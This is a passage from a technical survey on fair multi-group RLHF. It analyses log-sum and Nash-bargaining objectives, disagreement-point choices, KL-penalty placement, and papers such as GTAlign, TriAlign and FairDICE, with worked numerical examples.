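Neither result carries over directly to language models. The objective is concave in μ but not in the weights of a neural network, so gradient ascent can still get stuck. The hardness result depends on a nonlinear function of a total accumulated over several steps, whereas single-turn RLHF scores each response once. In the single-turn case, the per-response objective is ordinary RLHF with the fixed reward Σ_g log r_g(x, y). It is the easiest of the three to run because it needs no group weights and one response per prompt gives an unbiased gradient. The difficulty returns if a developer adds up rewards over a conversation and takes the logarithm of the total.

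The two objectives are easy to confuse. Siddique and colleagues criticize Fan and colleagues for maximizing expected welfare and argue that fairness requires maximizing the welfare of expected returns. But their central theorem shows that their method maximizes the expected welfare of the final totals, which they then equate with the welfare of expected returns. The two differ whenever totals vary between episodes. Their welfare function is a weighted sum with the largest weight on the worst-off user, but it is concave, so Jensen's inequality still applies. In their first experiment, they average the returns before applying the welfare function, so they train on one objective and report the other.

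### GTAlign: a square root for each response

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a product of utilities to two parties, the user and the language model itself. Each response receives the reward √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's welfare. The user's welfare is 50% answer quality, 20% suitable length and 30% a score for not making the user wait through long reasoning. The model's welfare, which is really a set of the developer's requirements, is 40% answer quality, 20% length and 40% following a prescribed format and reasoning correctly about payoffs.

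In the prescribed format, the model thinks about the situation, writes a table of payoffs for itself and the user, picks a strategy from the table, and responds. It can answer directly, ask a clarifying question, or do both. According to the paper, the model picks the strategy with the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs. But the instruction in the training prompt is to maximize their sum, and the prompt allows negative payoffs, for which the geometric mean may not exist. The product therefore enters through the training reward, not the model's reasoning.

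Zhu and colleagues justify the square root by requiring that welfare treat both parties alike, rise when either gains, and be zero when either has zero. The harmonic mean (the power average with p = −1) also meets these requirements, so they are not enough to determine the geometric mean.

This is a per-response objective, because the square root applies to each response, but it is not equivalent to the one with logarithms. Taking the logarithm of a single number does not change any ranking, but taking logarithms inside an average can. A response with utility close to zero can lower an average of logarithms without limit, whereas the square root never falls below zero. Both objectives would select B in the running example.

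Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety prompts, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge. Their most relevant baseline uses the plain average of U and L as the reward. Test results were as follows:

| Test set | User / model welfare, average reward | User / model welfare, √ reward | Mean √(UL), average reward | Mean √(UL), √ reward |
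|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.292 / 0.626 | 0.417 / 0.611 | 0.426 | 0.500 |
| Medium (writing) | 0.397 / 0.780 | 0.465 / 0.753 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| Ambig-QA (ambiguity) | 0.618 / 0.798 | 0.656 / 0.816 | 0.701 | 0.731 |
| WildGuard (safety) | 0.620 / 0.804 | 0.622 / 0.824 | 0.682 | 0.714 |

On the measure it was designed to maximize, the square-root reward beat the best baseline on each test set by an average of 7.2%. Answer quality, a fairer test, was 4.9% higher on the same basis. On three further datasets, √(UL) was 10.5% higher on average.

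On all four test sets in the table, the square-root reward produces a higher sum of U and L than the baseline trained on that sum (1.028 against 0.918 on Math, for example). A baseline that had fully optimized its own objective should not score lower on it, so the comparison may reflect how well each run trained as much as the merits of the two rewards. The table also has no error bars.

The experiment also provides little evidence about where to place the nonlinearity. Taking the square root after averaging U and L over responses gives 0.505, 0.592, 0.732 and 0.716 for the GTAlign model, within 1% of the reported averages. Answer quality is the largest component of both parties' utilities, so the two rarely conflict strongly.

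Three people also rated answers on a scale from 1 to 5. GTAlign averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for a model that had only imitated good examples. The raters did not see answers from the plain-average baseline, so we can't tell from their scores whether the square root helped.

### TriAlign: a logarithm for each social group

TriAlign comes closer to the multi-group setting, although its model is told which group it is addressing. Nguyen and colleagues want the model to adapt its style to the user while answering factual questions equally well for everyone. To build their training data, they had eight copies of a model answer the same question, each for a persona from a sampled social group. The copies received feedback on where they disagreed and could revise their answers over up to four turns. The researchers rewarded each answer for being correct and for matching the persona's preferred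 style, and penalized it for deviating from the copies' average correctness.

The objective is the average over groups of

E[R_i + λ log(R_i + ε)],

where R_i is the total reward of the copy that serves group i and ε keeps the logarithm finite. The logarithm is inside the expectation, so this is again a per-response objective. To optimize it on a fixed dataset, Nguyen and colleagues write Q(s, a) for the expected return after response a in situation s. They look for the policy with the highest average of Q + λ log(Q + ε) within a limited KL divergence from the policy π_D that generated the data. The solution is

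π*(a | s) ∝ π_D(a | s) · exp(Q/β) · (Q + ε)^(λ/β),

where β is the multiplier on the KL constraint. The power appears because exp((λ/β) log(Q + ε)) = (Q + ε)^(λ/β). They then fine-tune the model towards this policy with the weighted loss

−E[w(s, a) log π(a | s)], where w = exp(A/β) · (Q + ε)^(λ/β).

The advantage A is Q minus the average Q of all the groups at that turn, divided by their standard deviation.

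Nguyen and colleagues say that the factor (Q + ε)^(λ/β) forces the policy to improve in worst-case scenarios. An example that is not in the paper shows that the factor does sharpen choices among poor outcomes. With λ = β = 1 and a negligible ε, if a badly served group has two responses in the data with Q = 0.1 and 0.2, the better response gets twice the weight of the other. If a well-served group has two responses with Q = 0.8 and 0.9, the better one gets only 1.125 times the weight.

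But the badly served group's total weight is 0.3 and the well-served group's is 1.7, or 5.7 times as much. The overall objective would weight the groups by 1/0.15 and 1/0.85, which is the same ratio in favor of the badly served group. The exact solution π* would avoid this imbalance because its probabilities sum to 1 in every situation, but the loss leaves out the constant that ensures this. The other factor, exp(A/β), makes the imbalance worse. Two groups with Q = 0.15 and 0.85 have advantages of −1 and +1, so this factor gives the better-served group a further 7.4 times the weight.

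A more basic reason the logarithm does little to balance the groups here is that it doesn't change the best response for any group. Each group gets its own response, and Q + λ log(Q + ε) rises with Q, so the response that maximizes Q also maximizes this sum. Groups compete only because they share the parameters of one network, and in that competition the groups already doing well get the larger total weight.

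The ablation nevertheless shows a large improvement from adding the term. StereoSet is a test of social bias, and MMLU-Pro is a test of general knowledge:

| Version | StereoSet, mean / worst group | MMLU-Pro, mean / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.317 / 0.217 | 0.767 / 0.714 |
| TriAlign without the logarithm | 0.708 / 0.613 | 0.786 / 0.713 |
| TriAlign without the consistency penalty | 0.739 / 0.684 | 0.778 / 0.743 |
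| Full TriAlign | 0.788 / 0.773 | 0.805 / 0.800 |

The evidence is thin because the scores average two random seeds and the test covers six social groups represented by 120 synthetic personas. The two halves of the ablation also come from different conditions, since the prompt states the preferred style for StereoSet but not for MMLU-Pro. When the prompt states the style for MMLU-Pro, the full system's worst group scores 0.757 against a mean of 0.831, so most of the evenness across groups disappears.

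If the effect is real, it more likely comes from sharper selection than from a shift of weight towards worse-off groups. Wrong answers have low Q, so the extra factor pushes their weight towards zero, and groups with many wrong answers in the data stand to gain the most. Average accuracy also rises, as expected from sharper selection. Lowering β without the logarithm would also sharpen the selection, so a run with that change would show whether the logarithm contributes anything more.

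## Choosing the zero point of each group's utility

The examples so far took the rewards as given and set d_g = 0. Preference pairs cannot justify this choice because they do not determine the level of each group's rewards, and the log-sum optimum depends on that level. A developer who trains on comparisons therefore has to use other information to set the zero point.

### A constant that the comparisons leave open

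If a reward function r_g fits group g's comparisons, then r_g(x, y) + c_g(x) fits them equally well for any function c_g of the prompt, because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and c_g(x) cancels. The comparisons therefore don't determine c_g(x), which is one number per group for each prompt. Under the overall objective, only each group's average of c_g(x) over prompts matters, since group g's utility becomes U_g + E[c_g(x)]. The per-prompt and per-response objectives require a zero point for each group on every prompt.

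Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards has the same effect on the gain as lowering its d_g by that constant. In the running example, let a again be the probability of A, with B taking the rest. Setting the derivative of the log-sum objective to zero gives

a = (0.05 + 0.3 d₁ − 0.4 d₂) / 0.24,

cut off at 0 and 1. Response C stays unused for every disagreement point considered below. (As before, the calculations for this example do not come from a published source.)

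With d = (0, 0), the formula again gives A a share of 21%. Adding 1 to both groups' rewards raises that share to 62.5%, and adding 1.9 or more makes the policy always choose A, which is the utilitarian choice. In general, for a large constant c, log(c + U_g) is close to log c + U_g/c, so the sum of logarithms ranks policies almost as the plain sum does. A large enough offset therefore makes the log-sum objective effectively utilitarian, even if nobody intended that.

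Unequal offsets do more damage than equal ones. Adding 1 to only group 1's rewards makes the policy always choose B, and adding 1 to only group 2's makes it always choose A. In both cases, the group whose rewards were raised loses out because its utility appears higher, which gives it a smaller weight.

When each utility is defined as a constant C minus a loss, the choice of C can change which solution has the higher product of utilities. For example, if one solution has losses of 0 and 3 and another has losses of 2 and 2, their products are 1.75 and 2.25 at C = 3.5, so the second solution scores higher. At C = 5 the products are 10 and 9, so the first scores higher. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, use this kind of product to score solutions to problems with several decision-makers, but mistakenly write that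 C only keeps the utilities positive and does not affect the comparison between solutions.

### Four candidates for the baseline

The simplest option is to add a constant that makes every reward positive, then use zero on the shifted scale as the zero point. Every group then has a positive gain under every policy, so the logarithm is always defined. But this zero point has no moral significance, because it does not correspond to anything that could happen to the group. A different constant would fit the data equally well and give a different compromise between groups.

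A second candidate is the lowest possible reward, which is the group's score for its worst possible response, averaged over prompts. The gain then measures how far the group is above its worst outcome. A policy that gives every response some probability lifts all groups above this baseline, however much they disagree, except any group that is indifferent between all the responses to every prompt. The baseline also shifts with the unknown constants, so they cancel. In the example, d becomes (0.1, 0.2) and the policy always chooses B.

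However, this baseline depends on responses that nobody wants. Suppose the model could also give a gibberish response D, worth −1 to both groups. The optimum never uses D, yet adding it lowers both baselines to −1 and raises the share of A from 0 to 62.5%. A language model can produce endless gibberish, and a reward model's scores for it are extrapolated.

The third candidate is the reference policy's utility, d_g = U_g(π_ref). A group's gain is then how much training raised its utility, so if every group's gain is positive, training made no group worse off on average. The unknown constants cancel again, even if they differ by prompt, as long as the developer averages both policies' scores over the same prompts. This is also the natural choice for Nash's disagreement point if the model would stay unchanged without an agreement.

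The baseline's moral weakness is that it protects whatever advantage a group already has. With the uniform reference policy, d is (0.5, 0.433) and the optimum is 11% A. If the reference policy had instead given A 60% and the other two responses 20% each, d would be (0.66, 0.34) and the optimum would be 47% A. Group 1's utility would then be 0.687 instead of 0.544, only because the model's outputs suited it better before training.

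It is also sometimes impossible for every group to exceed this baseline. In the three-response example from Zhong and colleagues, the two halves of the population have opposite rankings, and their rewards add up to 1 for every response. Any gain for one half is therefore an equal loss for the other, so no policy improves on any reference policy for both halves. The log-sum objective then has no solution with this choice of d.

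The last candidate is the utility each group would get if the groups competed instead of cooperating. This treats the compromise as a deal between parties who each have an outside option, and it rewards groups that would do well in a conflict. The groups can all exceed this baseline only if competition is wasteful. Calculating it also requires someone to specify the game the groups would play, and RLHF has no obvious one. For example, if each group decides half of the model's responses, group 1 picks A and group 2 picks C, which gives utilities of (0.5, 0.4). The log-sum optimum with that baseline is 17% A.

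| Baseline | d | Share of A | Weights | Group 1 / group 2 utility | Group 1's utility if it overrates C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, rewards as given | (0, 0) | 21% | 1.71, 2.29 | 0.583 / 0.438 | 0.583 |
| Zero, after adding 1 to all rewards | (−1, −1) | 62.5% | 0.57, 0.76 | 0.750 / 0.313 | 0.750 |
| Lowest possible reward | (0.1, 0.2) | 0% | 2.5, 3.3 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Reference policy | (0.5, 0.433) | 11% | 22.5, 30 | 0.544 / 0.467 | 0.578 |
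| Each group decides half | (0.5, 0.4) | 17% | 15, 20 | 0.567 / 0.450 | 0.617 |

### What a group can gain by misreporting

The last column of the table shows what happens when group 1's annotators lie by choosing as though C's utility to them were 0.3 instead of 0.1. They risk little, because the optimum does not use C either way. But three of the baselines include C, so the lie raises d₁, which shrinks group 1's apparent gain and increases its weight. A group therefore benefits from appearing satisfied with the baseline. The lie helps most when the baseline is the worst response itself, and less when C is only one of three responses that the reference policy gives.

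This can also fail when the reference policy is the baseline. If group 1 claims a utility of 0.367 for C, the three responses lie on a straight line in the space of reported utilities, and no policy appears to improve on the reference for both groups.

A fixed zero prevents this lie from working, but not others. If group 1 rates the compromise B at 0.4 instead of 0.5, with d = (0, 0), the share of A rises to 43% and group 1's true utility rises from 0.583 to 0.673. A fixed constant also favors groups whose annotators choose more consistently. Suppose the developer adds 1 to all the fitted rewards. If group 2's annotators choose so consistently that their fitted rewards double before this shift, the share of A falls from 62.5% to zero. Scale invariance would prevent this, but it requires a baseline that scales with the rewards, as the lowest reward, the reference utility and the competitive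 utility do.

So a group can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences under each of the four choices. Zhong and colleagues assume that annotators are honest. They cite a later result by Kleine Buening and colleagues that pluralistic RLHF procedures, including the one Zhong and colleagues propose, need not be strategyproof (a rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting).

### Starting from zero gain

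The reference policy's utility is the most defensible moral baseline for each group, but RLHF starts training at the reference policy, where every group's gain, U_g − d_g, is zero. The log-sum objective and the weights 1/(U_g − d_g) are therefore undefined at the start of training.

A small move away from the reference policy does not help much. At 1% of the way to the optimum, the gains are 0.00044 and 0.00033, so the weights are 2,250 and 3,000, enough to outweigh any ordinary KL penalty. Most moves also leave at least one group worse off than the reference. Among mixtures of A and B, only those with between 0 and 22% A leave both groups better off. In the earlier example of a single update from the uniform policy, which used the weights for d = (0, 0), group 2's utility fell from 0.433 to 0.396, so its gain would be negative with the reference policy as the baseline.

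One remedy is to start by maximizing the smallest gain, min_g (U_g − d_g). This objective is defined even when gains are zero or negative, so training can begin at the reference policy and temporarily fall below the baseline. In the example, its optimum is 9.5% A and 90.5% B, where both gains are 0.038. Once both gains are clearly positive, the developer can switch to the log-sum objective, and the policy then moves to 11% A. If the smallest gain never rises above zero, either the optimizer has failed or no policy benefits every group. In the second case, the developer must lower at least one group's baseline, which is again a moral decision.

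After the switch, the policy has to stay in the region where all gains are positive. Training moves in finite steps, so an update can jump over the boundary of this region even though the logarithm sends the objective to minus infinity there. At the optimum in the example, a move towards always choosing A crosses group 2's boundary one eighth of the way there. The standard protection is to check each proposed update on fresh samples and halve it until every gain stays positive. A small enough step always passes, because utilities change continuously with the policy. Each attempt requires an extra round of sampling and scoring.

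The check relies on estimates, so a cautious developer would compare a lower confidence bound on each utility with d_g. At the optimum with 100 sampled responses, and treating d_g as known, subtracting two standard errors leaves gains of 0.019 and 0.014, so the policy passes. With fewer than about 32 responses, both bounds are negative and the same policy fails. It seems best to use the bounds only to accept or reject a step, because using them in the weights would more than double both weights here.

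### A two-phase optimizer from multi-objective learning

Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, combine a competitive baseline with a start at zero gain. They divide the parameters of a neural network with several losses into blocks, one per loss, and treat each block as a player that minimizes its own loss. The first phase runs this game until the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own block is close to zero, which they acknowledge is necessary but not sufficient for a Nash equilibrium. The losses at the end of this phase, δ_i, become the disagreement point.

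The second phase drops the division into players and trains the whole network to reduce

−Σ_i log(ε + softplus(δ_i − f_i)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(κz))/κ.

Here f_i is the current loss, so δ_i − f_i is the gain, and ε is a small constant. The softplus function is close to z when z is large and stays positive when z is zero or negative. Training starts at the disagreement point, where every gain is zero. With κ = 5, the value used in all the experiments, the softplus of zero is 0.139, so every loss starts with the same finite weight, about 3.6. Each update also pulls the parameters back towards the starting point, with a strength proportional to 1/(k + 1) at step k.

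The objective is always defined, but a finite objective can still have the wrong optimum. With ε negligible, no weight can exceed κ, however far a group falls below its baseline. In the running example, with the reference utilities as d, this surrogate with κ = 5 has its optimum at about 43% A, where group 2's utility is 0.370. That is below its baseline of 0.433, so the optimum breaks the condition that defines a bargaining solution. With κ = 100 the optimum is 11.3% A, close to the exact answer of 11.1%. The parameter κ has to be large compared with one over the typical gain, and a developer who doesn't know the size of the gains in advance can easily set it too low. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

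Foglia and colleagues report that their optimizer outperformed three established multi-objective methods on a network that solves the Burgers equation, a standard test problem from fluid dynamics, with one loss for each third of the spatial domain. The network consists of three small sub-networks, each mainly covering one third, so its parameters divide naturally among the players. A language model has no parameters that belong to one group of users, and a different division of its parameters could change the equilibrium and the baseline.

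### Positive values by assumption

Zhong and colleagues take the first of the four candidates, a fixed constant, and work out what can be proved with it. In the current revision of their paper, group m's reward for response a to prompt s is

R_m(s, a) = θ_m · φ(s, a) + C₀.

The feature vector φ(s, a) is the same for all groups. In practice it could be a pretrained model's internal representation of the prompt and response. The vector θ_m represents group m's preferences. Its length is at most B, and the length of φ is at most L, so θ_m · φ is never below −BL. Requiring C₀ > BL therefore makes every group's value positive under every policy. The paper states that C₀ cancels from every comparison, that different choices of C₀ may lead to different optimal policies, and that all the guarantees hold only for the chosen value.

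Even with C₀ fixed, each group's zero point also depends on the origin of the feature space. Adding the same vector v to every φ leaves all comparisons unchanged but shifts group m's rewards by θ_m · v, which differs between groups. The choice of origin therefore affects which group appears well off.

**The pessimistic objective.** The method first estimates all the θ_m together from the groups' labelled comparisons, on the assumption that they lie in a common subspace with only r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d. It then draws a confidence set around each estimate, narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide elsewhere. A policy's score is its Nash welfare under the least favourable preferences in those sets:

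Ĵ(π) = min over plausible θ₁, …, θ_M of ∏_m (E[R_m(s, π(s))])^(1/M),

where M is the number of groups. The method picks the policy with the highest score. Since all values are positive and each group has its own set, the minimum amounts to replacing every group's value by its lower confidence bound. These bounds cover errors in the reward model, whereas the bounds in the previous example covered the randomness of sampled responses.

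**The error bound.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's true Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* · √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per group. The r² term comes from the low-dimensional preferences. The second term is the error from estimating the shared subspace within d dimensions, and it falls as the number of groups M grows because every group's data helps to estimate that subspace. The logarithm appears because the guarantee covers all M groups at once. The coefficient C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give, and it is large if annotators rarely saw such responses. A lower bound shows that no method can do better than order C*√(r/n) in the worst case, which leaves a gap of about a factor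 of √r between the two bounds.

The bound also limits inefficiency. Any other deterministic policy that lowers no group's value can raise a group's value by at most a fraction of order M times the expression above.

The unstated constant matters for the choice of C₀. The proof converts errors in the groups' values into an error in their geometric mean, and the conversion factor is the largest possible value divided by the smallest. This ratio can be as high as (C₀ + BL)/(C₀ − BL), which grows without limit as C₀ approaches BL and falls toward 1 as C₀ increases. A larger C₀ therefore gives a tighter guarantee. It also brings the objective closer to the plain sum.

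All of this applies only to deterministic policies, so "best possible" means the best deterministic policy. This restriction is less severe with many prompts than with one, because a deterministic policy can favour different groups on different prompts.

The simulation has three prompts with nine responses each, and 24 groups in three equal clusters, with d = 24 and r = 3. Each cluster has a favourite response, and a fourth response is a compromise. Half of the groups in each cluster supply n comparisons and the other half supply 2n. The simulation varies n from 150 to 3,000, with 100 repetitions at each size. The constants are B = 1.06 and C₀ = 8.5, and the method searches all 729 deterministic policies.

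Its Nash welfare was closer to the optimum than that of three alternatives at every sample size. One alternative estimated each group separately and improved with more data. The other two pooled all comparisons into a single reward model, one of them after weighting the groups equally, and both stayed well short of the optimum however much data they had. At n = 150, the joint estimate of the preferences had an average error of 0.399, compared with 0.622 for separate estimates. At n = 3,000, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225.

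The confidence sets contained the true preferences of all 24 groups at once in 99% of runs with a scaling factor of 2.4, though the paper elsewhere gives the factor as 2.6. Only the proposed method used pessimism, so the policy comparison cannot separate the effect of pessimism from that of joint estimation. The estimation errors do isolate the effect of joint estimation, and they show a clear benefit. The theory would not have predicted this benefit at this scale. If one ignores the unknown constants, the three terms under the root are 9, 28.6 and 6.2, which total about 44, while estimating each group separately would give about 30.

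The simulation's results are for one value of C₀, but the optimum for other values can be recomputed from its published features. If we ignore the small differences within clusters, the optimum at C₀ = 8.5 gives each cluster its favourite response on one of the three prompts. The clusters' average rewards, not counting C₀, are then 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58. Above C₀ ≈ 18, the first cluster gets its favourite on two prompts. Above C₀ ≈ 38, it gets its favourite on all three, and the average rewards are 3.33, −0.42 and −0.58. The smallest value the theory permits is about 4.75, and the preference comparisons would be the same for every permitted value.

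Zhong and colleagues also give a method that needs no zero point, because it doesn't multiply group utilities. It takes the probability that each group prefers one response to another, averages these probabilities over groups, and looks for a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. This handles cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent. But the averaging is additive, and for two groups whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the same as the utilitarian choice.

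## What the KL penalty does to a log-sum objective

The running example has so far left out the charge for moving away from the reference policy. With that charge, the objective becomes

maximize over π: Σ_g log(U_g(π) − d_g) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL penalty removes the ties that made fixed weights useless in the example, and it gives the optimal policy an explicit formula. But the strength of the penalty then depends on the size of the groups' gains. The derivations and the numbers for the running example do not come from published work unless the text names a source.

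### The optimal policy

The sum of logarithms is concave in the response probabilities, and the KL divergence is strictly convex in them. Subtracting the KL penalty therefore makes the objective strictly concave, so it has exactly one optimum, provided that some policy gives every group a positive gain.

Take a single prompt, and let ν be the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

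Σ_g w_g r_g(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) − ν = 0, with w_g = 1/(U_g − d_g).

Solving for π(y), and repeating the argument for every prompt, gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ_g w_g r_g(x, y)/β) / Z_w(x),

where Z_w(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Ordinary RLHF has the same formula with a single reward in the exponent, and DPO is built on that version. Here the exponent contains the combined reward, with the same weights for every prompt.

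The formula defines the policy only implicitly, because the weights on the right depend on the policy on the left. In the running example with β = 1 and d = (0, 0), using the weights computed at the uniform reference gives 42% A, 37% B and 21% C, the same policy as the single update in the earlier discussion of the gradient. Recomputing the weights from that policy and applying the formula again gives 36%, 39% and 25%. After a few more rounds, the policy converges to 37.9% A, 38.3% B and 23.8% C, where the groups' utilities are 0.556 and 0.410 and their weights are 1.80 and 2.44.

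The per-response objective avoids this circularity because its reward is the fixed score Σ_g log r_g. At β = 1, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the product of its group rewards, which gives 37% A, 51% B and 12% C.

The strength of the penalty affects the two groups differently:

| β | A / B / C | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 21% / 79% / 0% | 0.583 | 0.4375 |
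| 0.1 | 30% / 69% / 1% | 0.616 | 0.410 |
| 0.3 | 38% / 50% / 12% | 0.601 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 38% / 38% / 24% | 0.556 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 36% / 36% / 28% | 0.534 | 0.419 |
| Infinite (reference) | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.500 | 0.433 |

Group 2 does worse at intermediate values of β than at either end. The penalty moves probability from B to A and C, and for group 2, A is 0.3 worse than B while C is only 0.1 better. For every β above about 0.01, group 2 ends up worse off than it would be without training. The objective allows this because it measures each group's utility from a baseline of zero rather than from the reference policy's utility.

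### A small convex problem for the weights

There is also a way to find the weights without computing a policy at each step. For any positive number z,

log z = min over w > 0 of (w z − log w − 1),

and the minimum is at w = 1/z. Substituting each group's gain for z turns the sum of logarithms into a weighted sum of utilities, with an outer minimization over the weights. The resulting expression is concave in the policy and convex in the weights, so the order of maximizing and minimizing does not matter. For fixed weights, the maximization over policies is an ordinary RLHF problem, and its maximum value is the average over prompts of β log Z_w(x). *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives this identity in a more general form, with KL charges for several reference models at once.

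Only the weights then remain as unknowns:

minimize over w > 0: E_x[β log Z_w(x)] − Σ_g w_g d_g − Σ_g log w_g.

This is the dual problem, which is convex and has one variable per group, however many prompts and responses there are. Its derivative with respect to w_g is U_g − d_g − 1/w_g, where U_g is group g's utility under the policy that the formula assigns to those weights. These derivatives are all zero exactly when each weight is the reciprocal of the gain U_g − d_g under that policy. In the example, the minimum is at the weights found above. After subtracting the constant 2 (the number of groups) that the dual leaves out, the minimum value is −1.499, the same as the best value of the original objective.

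Since Z_w(x) is an average over the reference policy's responses, a developer could in principle find the weights before training the policy. They would sample several responses per prompt from the reference policy, score each with every group's reward model, and minimize the dual on those scores. One ordinary RLHF run with these weights fixed would then lead to the log-sum optimum.

This shortcut needs many samples when the optimum is far from the reference policy, because a few rare responses with high combined rewards dominate Z_w(x). The number needed grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence. Small errors in the weights also matter more when β is small. In the example, overstating group 1's weight by 5% changes the odds of A against B by less than 4% at β = 1, but by a factor of about 30 at β = 0.01. Continuing to recompute the weights during training is therefore safer when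 the penalty is weak.

### The penalty depends on the gains

Let W be the sum of the group weights. The exponent in the optimal policy can be written as

Σ_g w_g r_g/β = (Σ_g (w_g/W) r_g) / (β/W).

The numerator on the right is a weighted average of the groups' rewards. The log-sum optimum is therefore the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce from this average with a penalty coefficient of β/W. When gains are small, W is large, so the effective penalty is weak and the policy moves far from the reference. As gains grow, W shrinks and the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

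The choice of disagreement point consequently affects how far the model moves, as well as the balance between groups. At β = 1, four of the baselines considered earlier give the following results:

| Baseline | Total weight W | Effective penalty β/W | A / B / C | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, after adding 1 to all rewards | 1.4 | 0.74 | 37% / 35% / 29% | 0.531 / 0.419 |
| Zero, rewards as given | 4.2 | 0.24 | 38% / 38% / 24% | 0.556 / 0.410 |
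| Lowest possible reward | 6.7 | 0.15 | 31% / 43% / 26% | 0.521 / 0.433 |
| Reference policy | 55 | 0.018 | 13% / 87% / 1% | 0.548 / 0.463 |

In the last row, the penalty has little effect, and the policy is close to the unpenalized optimum of 11% A and 89% B. This is worrying because the penalty is weakest when the gains are small, which is also when a reward model error of a given size matters most.

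W also grows with the number of groups. Two groups with gains of 0.5 have a total weight of 4, and ten such groups have 20. Averaging the logarithms instead of summing them lets a developer keep the same β while adding groups.

Implementation details can also change the effective penalty. If the code includes the KL term in the reward before normalizing advantages, normalization divides both by the same number and doesn't change their balance. GRPO implementations usually add the KL term to the loss separately. Normalizing the advantages then removes W only from the reward term, so the effective penalty no longer varies with the gains as the objective requires.

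### Rescaled rewards and the meaning of β

In ordinary RLHF, multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. *The Sign Estimator* uses this equivalence to argue that, when utilities are linear in a set of features, a developer only needs to learn the direction of the average utility vector, because an error in its length has the same effect as changing β. In the running example, ordinary RLHF on the sum of the two rewards with β = 1 gives A 39%, or 72% if all rewards are ten times as large.

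The log-sum policy stays the same in both cases, as long as the baseline scales with the rewards, because the objective is still scale-invariant after the KL term is added. The same is true when only one group's rewards grow. A developer who refits a reward model therefore doesn't have to retune β to account for a change in the model's scale.

β also acquires a simpler meaning. A policy change that costs one unit of KL divergence is worthwhile only if it multiplies the product of the groups' gains by more than e^β. At β = 0.05, for example, the product has to rise by more than 5.1%.

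This invariance has a drawback when a group's annotators have almost no preference. Suppose they choose nearly at random, so that their fitted reward differences are a hundredth of the usual size. In ordinary RLHF, such small differences would hardly move the policy. With the lowest reward or the reference utility as the baseline, the log-sum objective treats them as if they were full-sized. If the differences are only noise in the fit, the policy will optimize for that noise, and the KL penalty will restrain it no more than it would for a strong preference.

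### Subtracting the KL cost inside the logarithm

Xiong and Singh place the charge elsewhere. They subtract β · KL from each objective's expected reward, require every net value to be non-negative, and then combine the net values with a power average. The log-sum version of this is

maximize over π: Σ_g log(U_g − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − d_g).

This objective is still concave, because each net gain is a concave function of the policy and the logarithm is increasing and concave. The weights are now v_g = 1/(U_g − β · KL − d_g), and they multiply the KL gradient as well as the reward gradients. Their total therefore cancels:

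π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ_g p_g r_g(x, y)/β), with p_g = v_g / Σ_k v_k.

The effective penalty is β regardless of the size of the gain. In the example with β = 1 and d = (0, 0), the optimum is 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, much closer to the reference than before. An inside penalty of about 0.24 would give nearly the same result as the outside penalty of 1.

The difference is far greater when the reference policy's utility is the baseline. At β = 1, each group gains only about 0.001 over the reference with the penalty inside the logs, compared with 0.048 and 0.029 with the penalty outside. Both versions can still use this baseline if some policy benefits every group. A small enough step from the reference towards that policy keeps every group's gain larger than the penalty, because the gains grow in proportion to the step and the KL divergence grows with its square.

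However, putting the KL penalty inside the logs removes scale invariance, so the compromise between groups again depends on their reward scales. If group 2's rewards are multiplied by ten, the penalty becomes ten times smaller relative to that group's gain but stays the same relative to group 1's.

The inside version has a computational advantage because its weights p_g add up to 1. If π_g is the policy that ordinary RLHF would give group g alone, then for fixed weights the optimum is proportional to ∏_g π_g^(p_g), a weighted geometric mean of the separate policies. Xiong and Singh, who credit this formula to Shi and colleagues, use it to handle nonlinear averages with almost no further training. They define a target set of acceptable utilities, measure how far the current policy is from that set, and turn each step towards it into a problem with fixed linear weights. With an outside penalty,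 the optimum for fixed weights is a similar product, but it also includes the reference policy raised to the power 1 − W. In the running example this exponent is −3.24, which would magnify any error in the separate policies.

The placement of the KL penalty also matters when the prompt identifies the group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that, with separate prompts for each group and the penalty inside each group's term, the max-min optimum is the same as the ordinary RLHF optimum. The log-sum objective also has this optimum, because each group's term can be maximized independently. With the penalty outside these terms, the policy moves further from the reference on the prompts of groups with small gains, even though no group competes with another.

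Whether the KL penalty belongs inside or outside the logs depends on its purpose. If drift from the reference makes answers worse for everyone in ways that the reward models miss, it is reasonable to deduct that loss from each group's utility, inside the log. If the penalty is only a safeguard for the developer, placing it outside the logs ensures that rescaling a group's rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, but the developer has to monitor the drift. Setting a limit on the KL divergence and adjusting β to meet it would keep this scale invariance and still bound the drift.

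### FairDICE and the role of regularization

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) develops the log-sum objective with a divergence penalty for control tasks, where an agent acts in an environment and earns several kinds of reward. The agent learns offline, from a fixed record of another policy's actions. The distribution of states and actions in that record replaces π_ref, and the penalty is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes KL.

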